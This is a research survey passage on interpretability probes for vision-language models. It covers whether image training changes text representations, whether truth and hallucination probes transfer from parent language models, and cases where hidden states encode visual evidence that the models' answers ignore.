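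The attention results are also inconsistent. In the vision models, attention from concrete words was concentrated on fewer positions than attention from abstract words, and this difference was larger than in the text-only models. When Roy and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen2 and its vision version, they found no significant gap between the two models. They call this a negative result in the appendix but a successful replication in the discussion of limitations.

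The Llama pairs have a further problem. Meta argued in its Llama 3 report for freezing the language model's weights during image training, according to Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*. If Meta did this for the models Roy and colleagues used, a text-only prompt should produce the same hidden states in both models of a pair. Any differences would then have to come from something other than images, such as different model versions or settings.

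### Knowing a category and using it

Image training might help a model use what it knows without changing the knowledge itself. Qin and colleagues used questions about categories to test this on seven minimal pairs. They turned data on the contents of photographs into written descriptions and asked questions such as whether a scene with a dog contained any mammals. For each question, they also asked four versions that each named a wrong category, such as "fruits", and counted the set as correct only if the model got all five right.

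The VLM outperformed its text-only partner in six of the seven pairs. When Qin and colleagues left out the scene descriptions, most of the VLMs scored close to chance, so they had not simply memorised answers from the original image dataset.

The models' stored knowledge of categories had hardly changed. In most pairs, the text-only model and the VLM did about equally well on direct questions such as "Is it true that a cat is an animal?" Qin and colleagues also compared the vectors that each model uses to score words as possible next tokens. They applied a transformation that brings out category relations, then measured how similar each word was to every other word in each model. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.95 to 0.99.

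They did find a difference in how the models represented whole questions. For Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, they took the hidden state at the end of each prompt, reduced it to the two dimensions along which the prompts varied most, and trained a linear classifier to separate right categories from wrong ones. All the questions had the same correct answer, "no", so the classifier could not rely on detecting the answer. The classifier made fewer errors on Qwen2.5-VL.

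This is some of the best evidence that image training can make text representations easier to read, but it comes from one pair of models and two dimensions. A full linear probe might separate the questions equally well in both models if the text-only model encodes the distinction along less prominent dimensions. Qin and colleagues also say their analysis doesn't show that the clearer separation caused the better answers.

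Qin and colleagues looked for a link with vision by measuring how similar the members of a category look. Horses look much like other equines, for example, but fish and mammals look very different even though both are vertebrates. Where the VLM had outperformed its text-only partner, visual similarity predicted the VLM's accuracy. The relationship was less than half as strong in the text-only model and not statistically significant. This suggests that the pictures contributed to the gain, although Qin and colleagues call the result preliminary.

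### Finding facts in a long text

Some VLMs also beat their base models at finding facts in text unrelated to vision. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, gave Qwen models long lists of statements such as "Orange is liked by John" and "John lives in Mumbai", and asked where the person who likes oranges lives. Averaged over lists of different lengths, the VLMs outscored their base models by 0.2 points for Qwen2, 5.4 for Qwen2.5 and 15.3 for Qwen3.

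To find out why, Buzeta and colleagues trained a small transformer on a similar task about coloured shapes, first on text with up to eight shapes, then on pictures of the shapes, and finally on a mixture of 80% text and 20% pictures. On longer texts than any it had trained on, it got 69.5% right, compared with 37.2% for a model trained only on text.

Pictures take up more tokens than the text they replaced, so the model might have improved just because it trained on longer inputs. Buzeta and colleagues therefore trained another copy on text with meaningless tokens inserted between the shapes. That copy reached 57.5%, so longer inputs account for only part of the gain.

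Buzeta and colleagues also studied the mechanism. A model can link "red" with "circle" by position, for instance because both belong to the second item in the list, or by content, whatever the order. They built pairs of prompts where the two strategies would give different answers, and copied hidden states from one prompt's run into the other. The text-only model relied almost entirely on position in its last layer, and the image-trained one mostly on content. They suggest this is because a red circle can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position isn't useful. The Qwen models showed a smaller shift in the same direction. The ratio of content to position signals rose from 1.82 in Qwen3 to 2.46 in Qwen3-VL, and by less in the two earlier generations.

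This is causal evidence that image training can change how a model processes text. The change might matter for probes that decode facts such as who lives where, because those probes also depend on how the model links names to places. But Buzeta and colleagues did not test whether image training made those links easier to decode.

### Othello with pictures

Othello-GPT learned to track the board from lists of moves alone. In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained VisOthello on both lists of moves and pictures of the board. The pictures show the colour of every disc, which Othello-GPT had to work out from the moves.

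Chen and colleagues found that training on both kinds of data made models better at predicting the next move. They also found that VisOthello's representations were more robust to changes that did not affect the game, and that training on both kinds of data made the internal representations of different model designs more similar.

Greater robustness could help an overseer, because a probe is more likely to keep working if irrelevant changes barely affect the hidden states. Greater similarity between models would not help this way. VisOthello also learned from moves and pictures together, whereas most VLMs begin as language models.

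### Why the results differ

Retrieval questions and questions about scenes depend on linking items in the text. So does the viewpoint task, where a model has to match an object with a direction. If image training encourages models to link items by content, as Buzeta and colleagues found, it could help with all three without giving the model anything like a mental picture. Counting shapes from code depends on geometry instead, and Singh and colleagues found no gain on that task.

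Differences between model families can't explain everything, because the results for Qwen2.5 vary by task and size. Its VLMs did better at retrieval and at questions about categories, but not at counting shapes. On the viewpoint task, the VLM did better at 7 billion parameters but worse at 32 billion. The training recipe probably still matters. Qwen2.5-VL's developers updated the language model's weights during image training, so its representation of text could change. If a model's language weights are frozen during that training, its hidden states for text should stay the same.

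A VLM may also have had more text training than its base model, since developers often mix text into the later stages of training. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on written examples of the viewpoint task, and its score rose from 48.7% to 96.3%. When they updated only 32 attention heads, it rose to 78.7%. Both gains are much larger than the 7-point gap between the original VLM and its text-only partner. The fine-tuning examples closely matched the test, so ordinary text training would probably help less, but a small amount of relevant text could still produce a gap of that size.

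To separate the effect of images from that of extra text, researchers would need to train a third copy of the language model on the same additional text without the images, then run the same probes on all three models. Public pairs of a VLM and its base model usually lack this third model, so a difference between the two shows the combined effect of all the additional training, not just the images.

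## Do truth probes still work once a language model can see?

A vision-language model (VLM) inherits most of its weights from a text-only language model, so the signals that truth probes read may stay in the same place after training on images. That would be useful even if the images didn't make the model's beliefs easier to read, because people could apply what they had learned from the language model to the VLM.

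### Truthful heads in parent and descendant models

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this on attention heads in *The Truth Stays in the Family*. Their main text-only parent models were Vicuna-7B, whose descendants were LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, and Qwen2.5-7B, whose descendants were Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen2.5-Omni, which also handles sound.

Each test case has a context, a question and an answer. The answer is either faithful to the context or hallucinated, meaning it conflicts with the context. In one case, the context says the actress Isla Fisher was born in Oman, and the question asks which star of the film *Now You See Me* was born there. Choi and colleagues recorded each head's output at the last token of the answer and trained a separate linear probe on every head to predict whether the answer was faithful. A head's Truth Score is its probe's average accuracy over five different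 splits of the cases, each using four-fifths for training and the rest for testing.

They then checked whether the same heads scored well in parent and descendant. When both models worked on the same dataset, the scores correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98. But in two of the three versions of this test, the VLM read the same text as its parent with either no image or a plain black one. The shared dataset could also inflate the correlation. In the examples that Choi and colleagues print, the faithful answer is "Isla Fisher", while a hallucinated answer to another question is a full sentence. If that pattern is common, some heads could score well in both models by detecting answer length.

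A second test is more convincing because it used different datasets for the parent and descendant, one with text and the other with pictures. Vicuna's scores still correlated with those of its LLaVA descendants at about 0.51 to 0.64. With Mistral-7B, an unrelated language model, the correlation was 0.04 to 0.08. However, the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so we shouldn't expect the fifth head in a layer of Mistral to do the same job as the fifth head in Vicuna. Mistral could have equally good heads in other positions.

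Image training hardly changed the heads, which probably explains the match within a family. On Choi and colleagues' measure, the average difference in weights was about 0.03 between Vicuna and its descendants, and 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. They add that the changes were concentrated in early layers, while 16 of LLaVA-1.5's 20 best heads were in layers 10 to 31. This is weak evidence, because those layers make up 69% of the model, so chance alone would put about 14 of the 20 heads there.

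These results suggest that someone who knows which heads carry the signal in Vicuna can make a good guess about which heads carry it in LLaVA. They don't show that vision made truth easier to read, because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores. If image training lowered every head's Truth Score by ten points, the correlation would be 1. The comparison also covers only how well each head's probe works. The probes might use different directions in the two models, so Vicuna's probes might fail on LLaVA without retraining.

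"Truth" here means fidelity to the context the model received. One of the datasets, PhD, pairs pictures with descriptions that contradict them. If a description mentions a can that isn't in the picture, the answer "no, there is no can" counts as hallucinated for the language model, which reads the description, and as truthful for the VLM, which sees the picture. A high Truth Score therefore doesn't mean a head tracks what is true of the world.

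Choi and colleagues also tested whether the heads affect what the models say. They multiplied each head's output by

g = 1 + λ · norm(S)

where S is the head's Truth Score, norm rescales it relative to the other heads in the layer, and λ sets the strength of the change. Using Vicuna's scores, they reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an object not in the picture from 23.0% to 17.4%. Using LLaVA-1.5's own scores reduced it only to 21.6%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, its parent's scores reduced the share only from 11.4% to 10.8%, and the proportion of all mentioned objects that were not in the picture rose slightly, from 5.3% to 5.9%. On POPE, a test that asks whether an object is in a picture, the parents' scores changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +2.2 points on one set of images.

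The effects are small and uneven, but they suggest that scores from text alone can identify heads that matter for pictures. Reusing the scores also saves computing, since the whole procedure takes about 22 times as much on LLaVA-NeXT as on Vicuna.

### Predicting when a VLM's answer is wrong

Another kind of probe predicts whether a VLM's answer is reliable. Ashok and colleagues trained such probes on a version of LLaVA. They also found that VLMs recall facts much less well from a picture than from a name. For example, the model correctly answered that Stonehenge gained legal protection in 1882 when the question named the monument, but answered 1970 when it had to identify Stonehenge from a photograph. The researchers kept only questions where the model could identify the picture and recall the fact, so a wrong answer meant that it had failed to link the fact to the picture.

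They trained a linear probe on a hidden state from layer 20 to detect these failures. They compared it with always predicting the more common outcome, and with perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned its answer a lower probability. The table shows the percentage of cases each method classified correctly.

| Questions | More common outcome | Perplexity | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with a pictured digit | 81.5 | 55.0 | 99.3 |
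| Everyday objects and animals | 64.0 | 65.0 | 98.1 |
| Food | 66.5 | 67.7 | 94.6 |
| Landmarks | 52.8 | 68.3 | 92.6 |
| OKVQA | 51.3 | 60.2 | 64.3 |

The probe did far worse on OKVQA, a public set of questions about pictures that require outside knowledge. A model can get these questions wrong for many reasons, such as misidentifying the object or not knowing the fact, so a probe for one kind of failure should miss many errors.

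Ashok and colleagues then used the probe to decide which questions the model should answer. They trained it on three datasets and applied it to OKVQA without retraining. With the probe, the model answered 66.6% of the questions (coverage) but still got 39.2% of those answers wrong (risk). With perplexity, coverage was 58.0% and risk was 42.1%. The probe is a real improvement, since out of 100 questions it would let through about seven more right answers than perplexity and two more wrong ones.

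On the other three datasets, the probe increased coverage but also slightly increased risk. Averaging the probe with perplexity gave a more even result, increasing coverage by about 3.8 percentage points across the four datasets and reducing risk by about 0.3. The abstract presents larger figures, 7.87% and 0.9%, as absolute changes, but they are averages of relative changes.

Probes can also predict hallucinations before the model has written anything. In *HALP* (2026), probes on the hidden state at the question did this with an AUROC above 0.89 in seven of eight VLMs. At the best thresholds, refusing to answer when the probe flagged a likely hallucination would have prevented between 57% and 80% of hallucinations. But only 48% to 57% of the flagged answers were hallucinations, so about half of the refusals would have been unnecessary.

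Such a signal can score well without depending on the picture. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined five signals that researchers compute from a VLM's hidden states or attention to find invented objects in captions. They also tested a baseline that used only the word's position, because invented objects tend to appear late in a caption. Averaged over six VLMs, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the best of the five signals. The internal signals had a clearer advantage on some newer models, such as Qwen3-VL-8B, where the best one reached 0.79 and the baseline 0.74.

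Chen and colleagues then deleted the sentences before an object's name, which moved the name closer to the start of the caption. In a separate test, they replaced those sentences with text unrelated to the picture, which left the name's position almost unchanged. Position explained 93% and 98% of the change in the two scores that use attention. When a prompt made VLMs invent objects earlier in their responses, the scores that relied on position fell almost to chance.

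These five scores are fixed formulas rather than trained probes, but a probe could learn the same shortcut. *TruthPrInt* (2025) trains a detector on the hidden state just before each object's name in a caption, so it needs the same baseline. Its labels are also imperfect, because it counts an object that is in the picture as hallucinated if the reference description leaves it out.

### Stable answers and stable knowledge

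A model may give the same correct answer under two conditions but rely on different parts of its hidden states. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models*, using 15 models and 19,452 facts about species and landmarks. They use "latent knowledge" to mean the stored facts behind a model's answers, whether or not the model reports them. They asked multiple-choice questions, then reworded or translated them, reordered the options, or used a closer or more distant photograph.

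Their first metric, the margin retention score (MRS), measures how well the model's first answer keeps its lead over the alternatives. A model gives each option a numerical score, called a logit, before choosing. Shi and colleagues take the change in the hidden states between two conditions and estimate how much it would shift each logit. For each alternative k, let gₖ be the first answer's original lead and cₖ the amount by which the alternative catches up. Then

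D = the largest value of cₖ/gₖ, or 0 if no alternative catches up

MRS = 1/(1 + D)

with D averaged over three layers. Suppose the first answer leads by 4 and a new photograph reduces the lead by 1. D is then 0.25 and MRS is 0.8. If the alternative draws level, MRS is 0.5. The first answer doesn't have to be correct.

The second metric, support-structure stability (KSS), applies only when the first answer is correct. Shi and colleagues use gradients to estimate how much each block of entries in the hidden state helps the correct answer beat its strongest rival. If block b provides support d_b originally and d′_b under the new condition, then

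KSS = 2 Σ min(d_b, d′_b) / (Σ d_b + Σ d′_b)

For example, if two blocks provide support of 3 and 1 at first, and 1 and 3 afterwards, the total hasn't changed but KSS is 2 × (1 + 1)/8 = 0.5.

LLaVA-1.5-13B correctly placed a museum in Brisbane both when the question was reworded and when the photograph was closer. MRS was high in both cases (0.99 and 1.00), but KSS was 0.97 for the new wording and only 0.43 for the closer photograph. A probe trained on one view might therefore read a part of the hidden state that the model relies on less in another view. Shi and colleagues didn't train probes, so we can't tell from their results how often that happens.

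Both metrics help predict whether the model will stay correct. Shi and colleagues compared inputs with high and low KSS on which the models were equally confident, then repeatedly made random changes to the images. The models stayed correct throughout on 97.7% of the high-KSS inputs and 89.3% of the low-KSS ones. An overseer couldn't use KSS directly to check an answer, though, because calculating it requires already knowing the correct one.

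Larger models were not always more stable. The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 was more accurate than the 9-billion-parameter version (89.4% versus 86.8%), but its average MRS was lower (0.927 versus 0.946). In all 15 models, translating the question lowered KSS more than changing the photograph did. The main comparison includes no text-only models, so it doesn't show whether learning from images makes knowledge more or less stable.

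### Contrast pairs about pictures

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for truth without labels, needs pairs of inputs with opposite truth values. For a VLM, researchers could show a photograph, ask "Is there a dog in the picture?" and record the hidden states once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The photograph is the same both times, so a probe can't tell the two versions apart by the picture alone.

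*Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) uses another kind of pair for a different purpose. It pairs a true statement about a picture with a false one that changes a single attribute, relation or number, such as "There are two cups" and "There are three cups". This works when someone has already checked the picture. On unlabelled pictures, both statements could be false, which would break CCS's assumption that exactly one is true. Adding "not" would solve that problem, but *Learning to Detect Cross-Modal Negation* (2026) notes that current VLMs struggle with negation, so "Yes" and "No" are probably safer.

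The choice matters because, as Farquhar and colleagues suggest, CCS's performance may depend largely on the pairs and rather little on the consistency loss. *UHP Detection* (2026) uses a related method that needs no hidden states. It changes the logical polarity of a yes-or-no question about an image and treats inconsistent answers as a sign of hallucination.

There is little evidence on how well CCS works with pictures. *JailBound* (2025), a paper mainly about attacks on VLMs, reports that CCS clearly separated positive from negative statements, giving readings near 1 and 0. CCS training pushes readings towards those extremes, so the method itself partly produces this separation. A small GitHub project by ducndh, *Toward Understanding Hallucinations through Latent Knowledge*, ran CCS on LLaVA-1.5-7B with questions from POPE. Its code tests whether a probe trained on pairs about hallucination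 also works on pairs about truth, but the project's description gives no results.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes CCS among 16 hallucination detectors, but all 17 of its datasets are text. No one seems to have compared how CCS performs on a VLM and on its parent language model, using the same facts in pictures and in text.

### Models that produce no sentences

Truth probes need a model that treats a sentence as a claim, and many robot models don't. Someone could replace OpenVLA's instruction with the sentence "The bowl is in the gripper" and probe the hidden states. But the model has learned to treat text in that position as a task, so the probe might find a goal instead of a belief. Adding "Yes" or "No" would not help, because the model's robot training didn't include answering questions. A model trained on video alone couldn't process the sentence.

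Researchers could question the VLM inside a robot model such as π0.5. Choi and colleagues' results make it plausible that the VLM's most useful heads would be the same ones as in the original language model. But they didn't test any robot models, and robot training may change the weights more than image training did. Even if the VLM answered truthfully, the separate module that produces movements might not have used the same information.

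Researchers could use CCS on pairs of scenes instead of pairs of sentences, since it can find properties other than truth, as *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) points out. They could render a kitchen with a drawer open and again with it closed, then search for a direction that gives the two scenes opposite readings. They would need to vary which scene came first in the pair. CCS subtracts each side's average, which would remove much of the signal they wanted if the open drawer always came first. The search could also find something else that changes with the drawer, such as a shadow. Even with text, the paper finds that CCS doesn't reliably reach a good solution on every dataset.

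If the search succeeded, the resulting probe would work only for drawers. A truth probe that generalises well can assess any claim someone writes down, including claims nobody had in mind when training it. If a model doesn't process sentences, people have to decide in advance which facts to read and find a direction for each one. They can label those facts exactly in a simulator, so an ordinary probe trained with labels is usually simpler for a robot model.

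## When a model sees one thing and says another, can the probe tell what it saw?

A VLM can give an answer that contradicts a picture even when a probe can decode the right answer from the model's hidden states. Researchers call this a representation-action gap. A probe could help an overseer most in these cases, because the model's answer alone would mislead. But the probe helps only if it decodes what the model took from the picture, and it can score just as well by using a clue in the wording of the question.

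### False details in questions about films

In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in omnimodal models, which take in video, sound and text together. Their benchmark, IMAVB, has 500 film clips of one to five minutes, with four questions about each. In one clip, a man in a dark suit faces a younger man in a maroon polo shirt. The first question describes this correctly and asks about the colour of a woman's dress. The second is the same except that it calls the shirt blue. The other two ask about a line of dialogue. One correctly mentions the string melody in the background, and the other calls it a loud drumbeat.

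Each question has four possible answers and two other options, one for reporting a false visual detail in the question and one for reporting a false audio detail. When a question contains a false detail, the correct response is to report it. A language model wrote the questions, and the researchers checked all 2,000 against the clips and edited 63. The table shows the percentage of correct responses from eight open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

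| Model | Accurate visual question | Accurate audio question | False visual detail | False audio detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 71.0 | 71.6 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| OmniVinci | 75.4 | 71.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4 | 69.0 | 16.0 | 0.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6 | 54.2 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 74.8 | 69.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 13.8 | 0.6 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8 | 66.6 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
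| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6 | 46.6 | 72.8 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 53.8 | 94.0 | 48.6 |

Seven of the eight open models rejected at most 16.2% of the false visual details and at most 6.6% of the false audio details. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini rejected far more, but they also rejected many accurate questions, so part of their success comes from rejecting questions more often in general.

A model might notice the error and answer anyway, just as a person might treat "blue" as a slip because the dress is red whatever the colour of the shirt. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also asked the models directly whether each description was accurate, and why. The open models got 51 to 55% of these questions right, where guessing would give 50%. OmniVinci, for example, rejected 86.8% of the false visual details but accepted only 22.4% of the true ones. A milder prompt, which warned that a detail might be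 wrong, raised Qwen2.5-Omni's rejection of false visual details from 16.0% to 40.8% but barely changed its result for sound.

### How much the wording gives away

Nguyen and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of each prompt to find out whether the models had registered the false details. One probe separated questions with a false visual detail from accurate questions, and another did the same for sound. They kept all the questions about a clip together in either the training set or the test set, and they report results from the best layer for each model. The visual probe reached 86% on Qwen2.5-Omni, which had rejected only 16% of the false visual details.

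The 16% is the share of false details the model caught, while the 86% is the share of all questions, accurate and false, that the probe classified correctly. The probe's data had two accurate questions for every false one, so a probe that called every question accurate would score 66.7% without catching any false details.

Some of the false questions can also be identified by their wording. A classifier that saw only the text of the question, with no information from the film or the model, scored 73.4% for vision and 71.4% for sound. This may be because a language model invented the false details, and invented details can sound slightly unnatural. In the example above, the drumbeat "swells", a word that better suits a string melody.

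Nguyen and colleagues tried to remove this advantage. They found the directions in the hidden states that predict a numerical summary of the question's text, deleted them, and retrained the probes on what remained.

| Method | Visual details | Audio details |
|---|---|---|
| Calling every question accurate | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Classifier that sees only the question's words | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Probe on hidden states | 76.5–86.0% | 64.9–78.8% |
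| Probe after deleting text directions | 76.7–80.7% | 65.0–69.5% |

The ranges cover seven open models but not Baichuan-Omni-1.5. Its probes scored about 99% at the second layer, probably before the model could have compared the question with the film.

For vision, the corrected probes beat the words-only classifier by 3 to 7 points, which is the best estimate of how much of their accuracy comes from what the model saw. For sound, they did worse than the words-only classifier and about as well as labeling every question accurate, so there is little reason to think they picked up anything the models had heard.

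Even the margin attributed to vision may be too large. A classifier trained on the numerical summary scored only 66.8%, so the summary misses some of the clues that individual words provide. Those clues could have survived the deletion. A more direct control would be to run the same model on the same question without the clip and train the same probe. Any remaining accuracy would have to come from the text.

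### Feeding the probe's reading back into the answer

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the signal could improve the models' answers. They trained a small non-linear probe on 500 of the questions to estimate P, the probability that a question contains a false detail. When P is high, their method, probe-guided logit adjustment, raises the logits of the two rejection options by

boost = sigmoid(γ(Pᵖ − α)) × (sΔ + δ)

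where Δ is the lead of the best ordinary answer over the better rejection option. The other symbols are settings that the researchers tuned for each model. A further term corrects for a model's tendency to prefer one rejection option over the other.

Suppose an ordinary answer leads by 4, and the settings are γ = 2, p = 1, α = 0.5, s = 1 and δ = 5. If the probe is certain that a detail is false, the boost is sigmoid(1) × 9, or about 6.6, and the model rejects the question. If the probe is certain that the question is accurate, the boost is sigmoid(−1) × 9, or about 2.4, and the model gives the ordinary answer.

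Averaged over the eight open models, the method raised the share of false details that the models correctly rejected from 11% to 54%, but accuracy on accurate questions fell from 65% to 52%. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the two, rose from 38.0% to 53.0%. When the researchers limited the fall in accuracy on accurate questions to 3 points, balanced accuracy rose by 9.9 points.

Much of this gain comes from rejecting more questions of every kind. A system that rejected everything, and named the right sense each time, would have a balanced accuracy of 50%. The probe still helped, because rejecting 54% of questions at random would have cut accuracy on accurate questions to about 30%. The gain shows that the probe's signal is useful, but the signal could have come from the questions' wording rather than the film. The same adjustment driven by a words-only classifier might work nearly as well.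 Oddly, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 gained the least, although its probe was the most accurate by far.

A little of the signal already appears in the models' output. The seven models that rarely rejected anything ranked the correct rejection option second for 23.0% of questions with a false detail, compared with 15.2% of the accurate versions of those questions.

### When the picture contradicts the prior

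In IMAVB the question is wrong about the clip. A question can also be perfectly fair while the picture shows something the model doesn't expect, which sets the image against the model's prior. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied such conflicts in eleven open VLMs with eight different designs. In one picture, a pirate has an eagle on his shoulder where most people would expect a parrot. They used a picture only if the model favoured the expected answer when it had no image. They then measured

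margin = logit(eagle) − logit(parrot)

A positive margin means the model favours what the picture shows. In the main set of pictures, the picture's answer won 64 to 82% of conflicts, depending on the model.

Two cues influenced which answer won: how clear the picture was and how strong the prior was. Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted the equation

log-odds that the image wins = a log τ − bπ + c

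Here τ is the image's clarity, which is 1/(1 + σ²) for a blur of strength σ, and π is the strength of the prior, measured without the image. For LLaVA-1.5, a is 0.31 and b is 0.22. Suppose a sharp image has a 73% chance of winning. A blur of strength 3 gives τ = 0.1 and lowers that chance to about 57%. Strengthening the prior by one logit instead lowers it to 68%, and both changes together lower it to about 52%.

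Both weights were reliably positive in ten of the eleven models, and the effect of one cue did not detectably depend on the other. Clarity mattered in the same way for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. However, the two cues explained only 3 to 10% of the variation in outcomes. An overseer could use them to identify conditions, such as fog, in which a model is more likely to ignore a picture, but not to predict a particular answer with much confidence.

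Most of the image's influence came from the object that contradicted the prior. Blurring only that object lowered the margin by 0.6 to 1.9 logits, while turning an equal area elsewhere grey hardly changed it. When the whole image was badly blurred, restoring the object alone raised the image's share of wins by 10 to 35 points. Sharpening the object in a clear image did not help.

### A readout that predicts the answer

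Vankadaru and DuTell tested where the picture's evidence enters the answer. They ran each model on a colour picture and replaced some of its hidden states with those from a grey copy, one group of layers at a time, at either the image positions or the position where the answer begins. If the replacement lowered the margin as much as showing the grey picture did, the evidence must have been at those positions in those layers. It was at the image positions in the early layers and at the answer position in later ones. The crossover came between 53% and 74% of the way through the network.

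By that depth, the hidden state often shows which answer the model will give. Vankadaru and DuTell took the hidden state at the answer position in layer 20 of 32 and calculated the logits it would give the two answers if the network ended there. On three LLaVA models, this readout, which needs no training, separated conflicts where the model would follow the image from those where it would follow its prior, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.83. At the same relative depth, it was close to chance on Fuyu (0.54) and Qwen2.5-VL (0.58), where the evidence crosses over later.

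The readout predicts what the model will say, whether or not it is true. If the model is about to call the eagle a parrot, an accurate readout gives "parrot". An overseer would learn the answer slightly early but would have no new reason to doubt it. A probe for what the model saw would have to give "eagle" instead, so a readout that scores well at predicting answers can fail at detecting what the model saw.

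Removing the picture's influence was also easier than restoring it. For each model, Vankadaru and DuTell identified the 20 attention heads that most promoted the image's answer. In seven of the eight designs, replacing these heads' output with its average reversed 4 to 25% of the cases where the image had overridden the prior. Amplifying the same heads threefold restored the image's answer in only 12 to 33% of the cases where the prior had overridden it. On a second set of pictures, this worked better than amplifying random heads in only five of nine models.

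In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had more success by changing the picture. They found that a VLM's deeper layers often attend to the right part of a picture even when its answer is wrong, and that highlighting that part improved accuracy in four model families. Highlighting may help most when a detail is hard to find in a cluttered picture, and less with the pirate picture, where the model has usually found the bird already. Attention is also weaker evidence than a probe's reading, because a model can attend to the right place without correctly representing what is there.

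### Counting a third leg

Researchers need a probe for the fact itself to find out whether a model represents the right answer when it gives the expected one instead. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, trained such probes on pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. They use "visual ignorance" for cases where a model can represent the relevant evidence but doesn't use it to answer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones, and most of its errors on the edited pictures came from repeating the familiar number.

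The researchers trained a non-linear probe at each layer to predict the number, from 1 to 9, and examined the cases where the model gave the familiar number for an edited picture. In half of these cases, the probe at some intermediate layer gave the true number a probability above 50%. In the larger 7B model, this happened in 62.5% of cases. They counted only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on new pictures. Success at any one of them was enough, which is easier than succeeding at a layer chosen in advance. In the remaining cases, the model may never have represented the extra leg in a form that the probe could decode.

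Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the states the probes had read affected the answer. As the 3B model processed the ordinary picture, they replaced its hidden state at the end of the prompt with the one from the edited picture. In the middle layers, this had almost no effect on the answer. At layer 27 of 36, the shift towards the edited number jumped from 0.07 to 0.22 logits, and it reached 0.30 at the last layer. Replacing the last layer's state has the same effect on the answer as showing the model the edited picture, so the edit itself shifted the answer by only 0.3 logits on average.

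The probes had read the same position, so the number they decoded in the middle layers had little effect on the answer from there. The jump at layer 27 happened in the attention step, which suggests that the model gathered the evidence again from other positions. Layer 27 is about three-quarters of the way through the network, close to where Vankadaru and DuTell found the crossover in the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL.

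Ordinary benchmarks can miss this kind of failure. Zhou and colleagues blurred the pictures in RePOPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present. About half the answers stayed the same at every level of blur, even when outlines were unrecognisable, and more than 90% of those answers were correct.

### A worker at a safe distance

A stronger influence can also override encoded evidence that reaches the output. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, pasted the same worker close to an excavator and far from it in 355 construction scenes, then asked two VLMs whether the worker was in danger of being struck. Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised a false alarm for 74% of the distant workers, and InternVL3.5-8B did so for all of them.

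Linear probes distinguished near workers from far ones in scenes they had not trained on, with an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL. The models' own hazard scores did so less well, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.63. The scores did respond to distance, and were higher for the nearer worker in about three-quarters of the pairs. But adding a worker anywhere in the scene raised the score more than moving the worker into the danger zone did, 2.4 times as much in Qwen and 3.2 times as much in InternVL. Both models had apparently learned to associate workers and excavators with danger, and distance affected their scores too little to outweigh that association.

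Zhou used the probe to correct Qwen by pushing its hidden state away from "hazard" only when the probe indicated that the worker was far away. Qwen then cleared 58% of the safe scenes while still catching 78% of the dangerous ones. Raising the alarm threshold instead cleared only 36% of the safe scenes for the same share of dangers caught. No correction of this kind changed any of InternVL's answers.

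Another limit is that the probe could identify what the model had seen only in edited scenes like those used to train it. On 140 ordinary photographs of workers and excavators, its AUROC was 0.52, no better than guessing. In the edited scenes, one upright worker moved along roughly the same strip of ground, while the photographs had several workers, odd angles and people partly hidden from view.

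### Declining to answer

The strongest evidence that a probe can detect something in the picture that the answer leaves out comes from questions that cannot be answered from a photograph. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) built a set of 1,852 questions, half of them unanswerable, and took more care than most to remove clues from the wording. They trained a classifier on the text alone, discarded the questions it classified easily, and had another model check the unanswerable ones against the photographs. On the finished set, classifiers given only the question or only the picture each scored 48%. On an earlier benchmark for the same purpose, a classifier given only the question scored 90%.

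Eight open VLMs declined to answer only 11.4% of the unanswerable questions when they received just the photograph and the question. When He and Chen asked them whether each question was answerable, the same models identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones, but they also wrongly rejected 23% of the answerable ones. Three closed models declined to answer 16.3% of the unanswerable questions and identified 94.9% when asked.

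The hidden states differed in a similar way between answerable and unanswerable questions whether or not the prompt asked if the question was answerable. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the researchers computed a direction as the difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of question when the model was judging answerability. This direction separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.92. On hidden states from ordinary answering, its AUROC was still 0.90, even though the model usually invented answers to the unanswerable ones.

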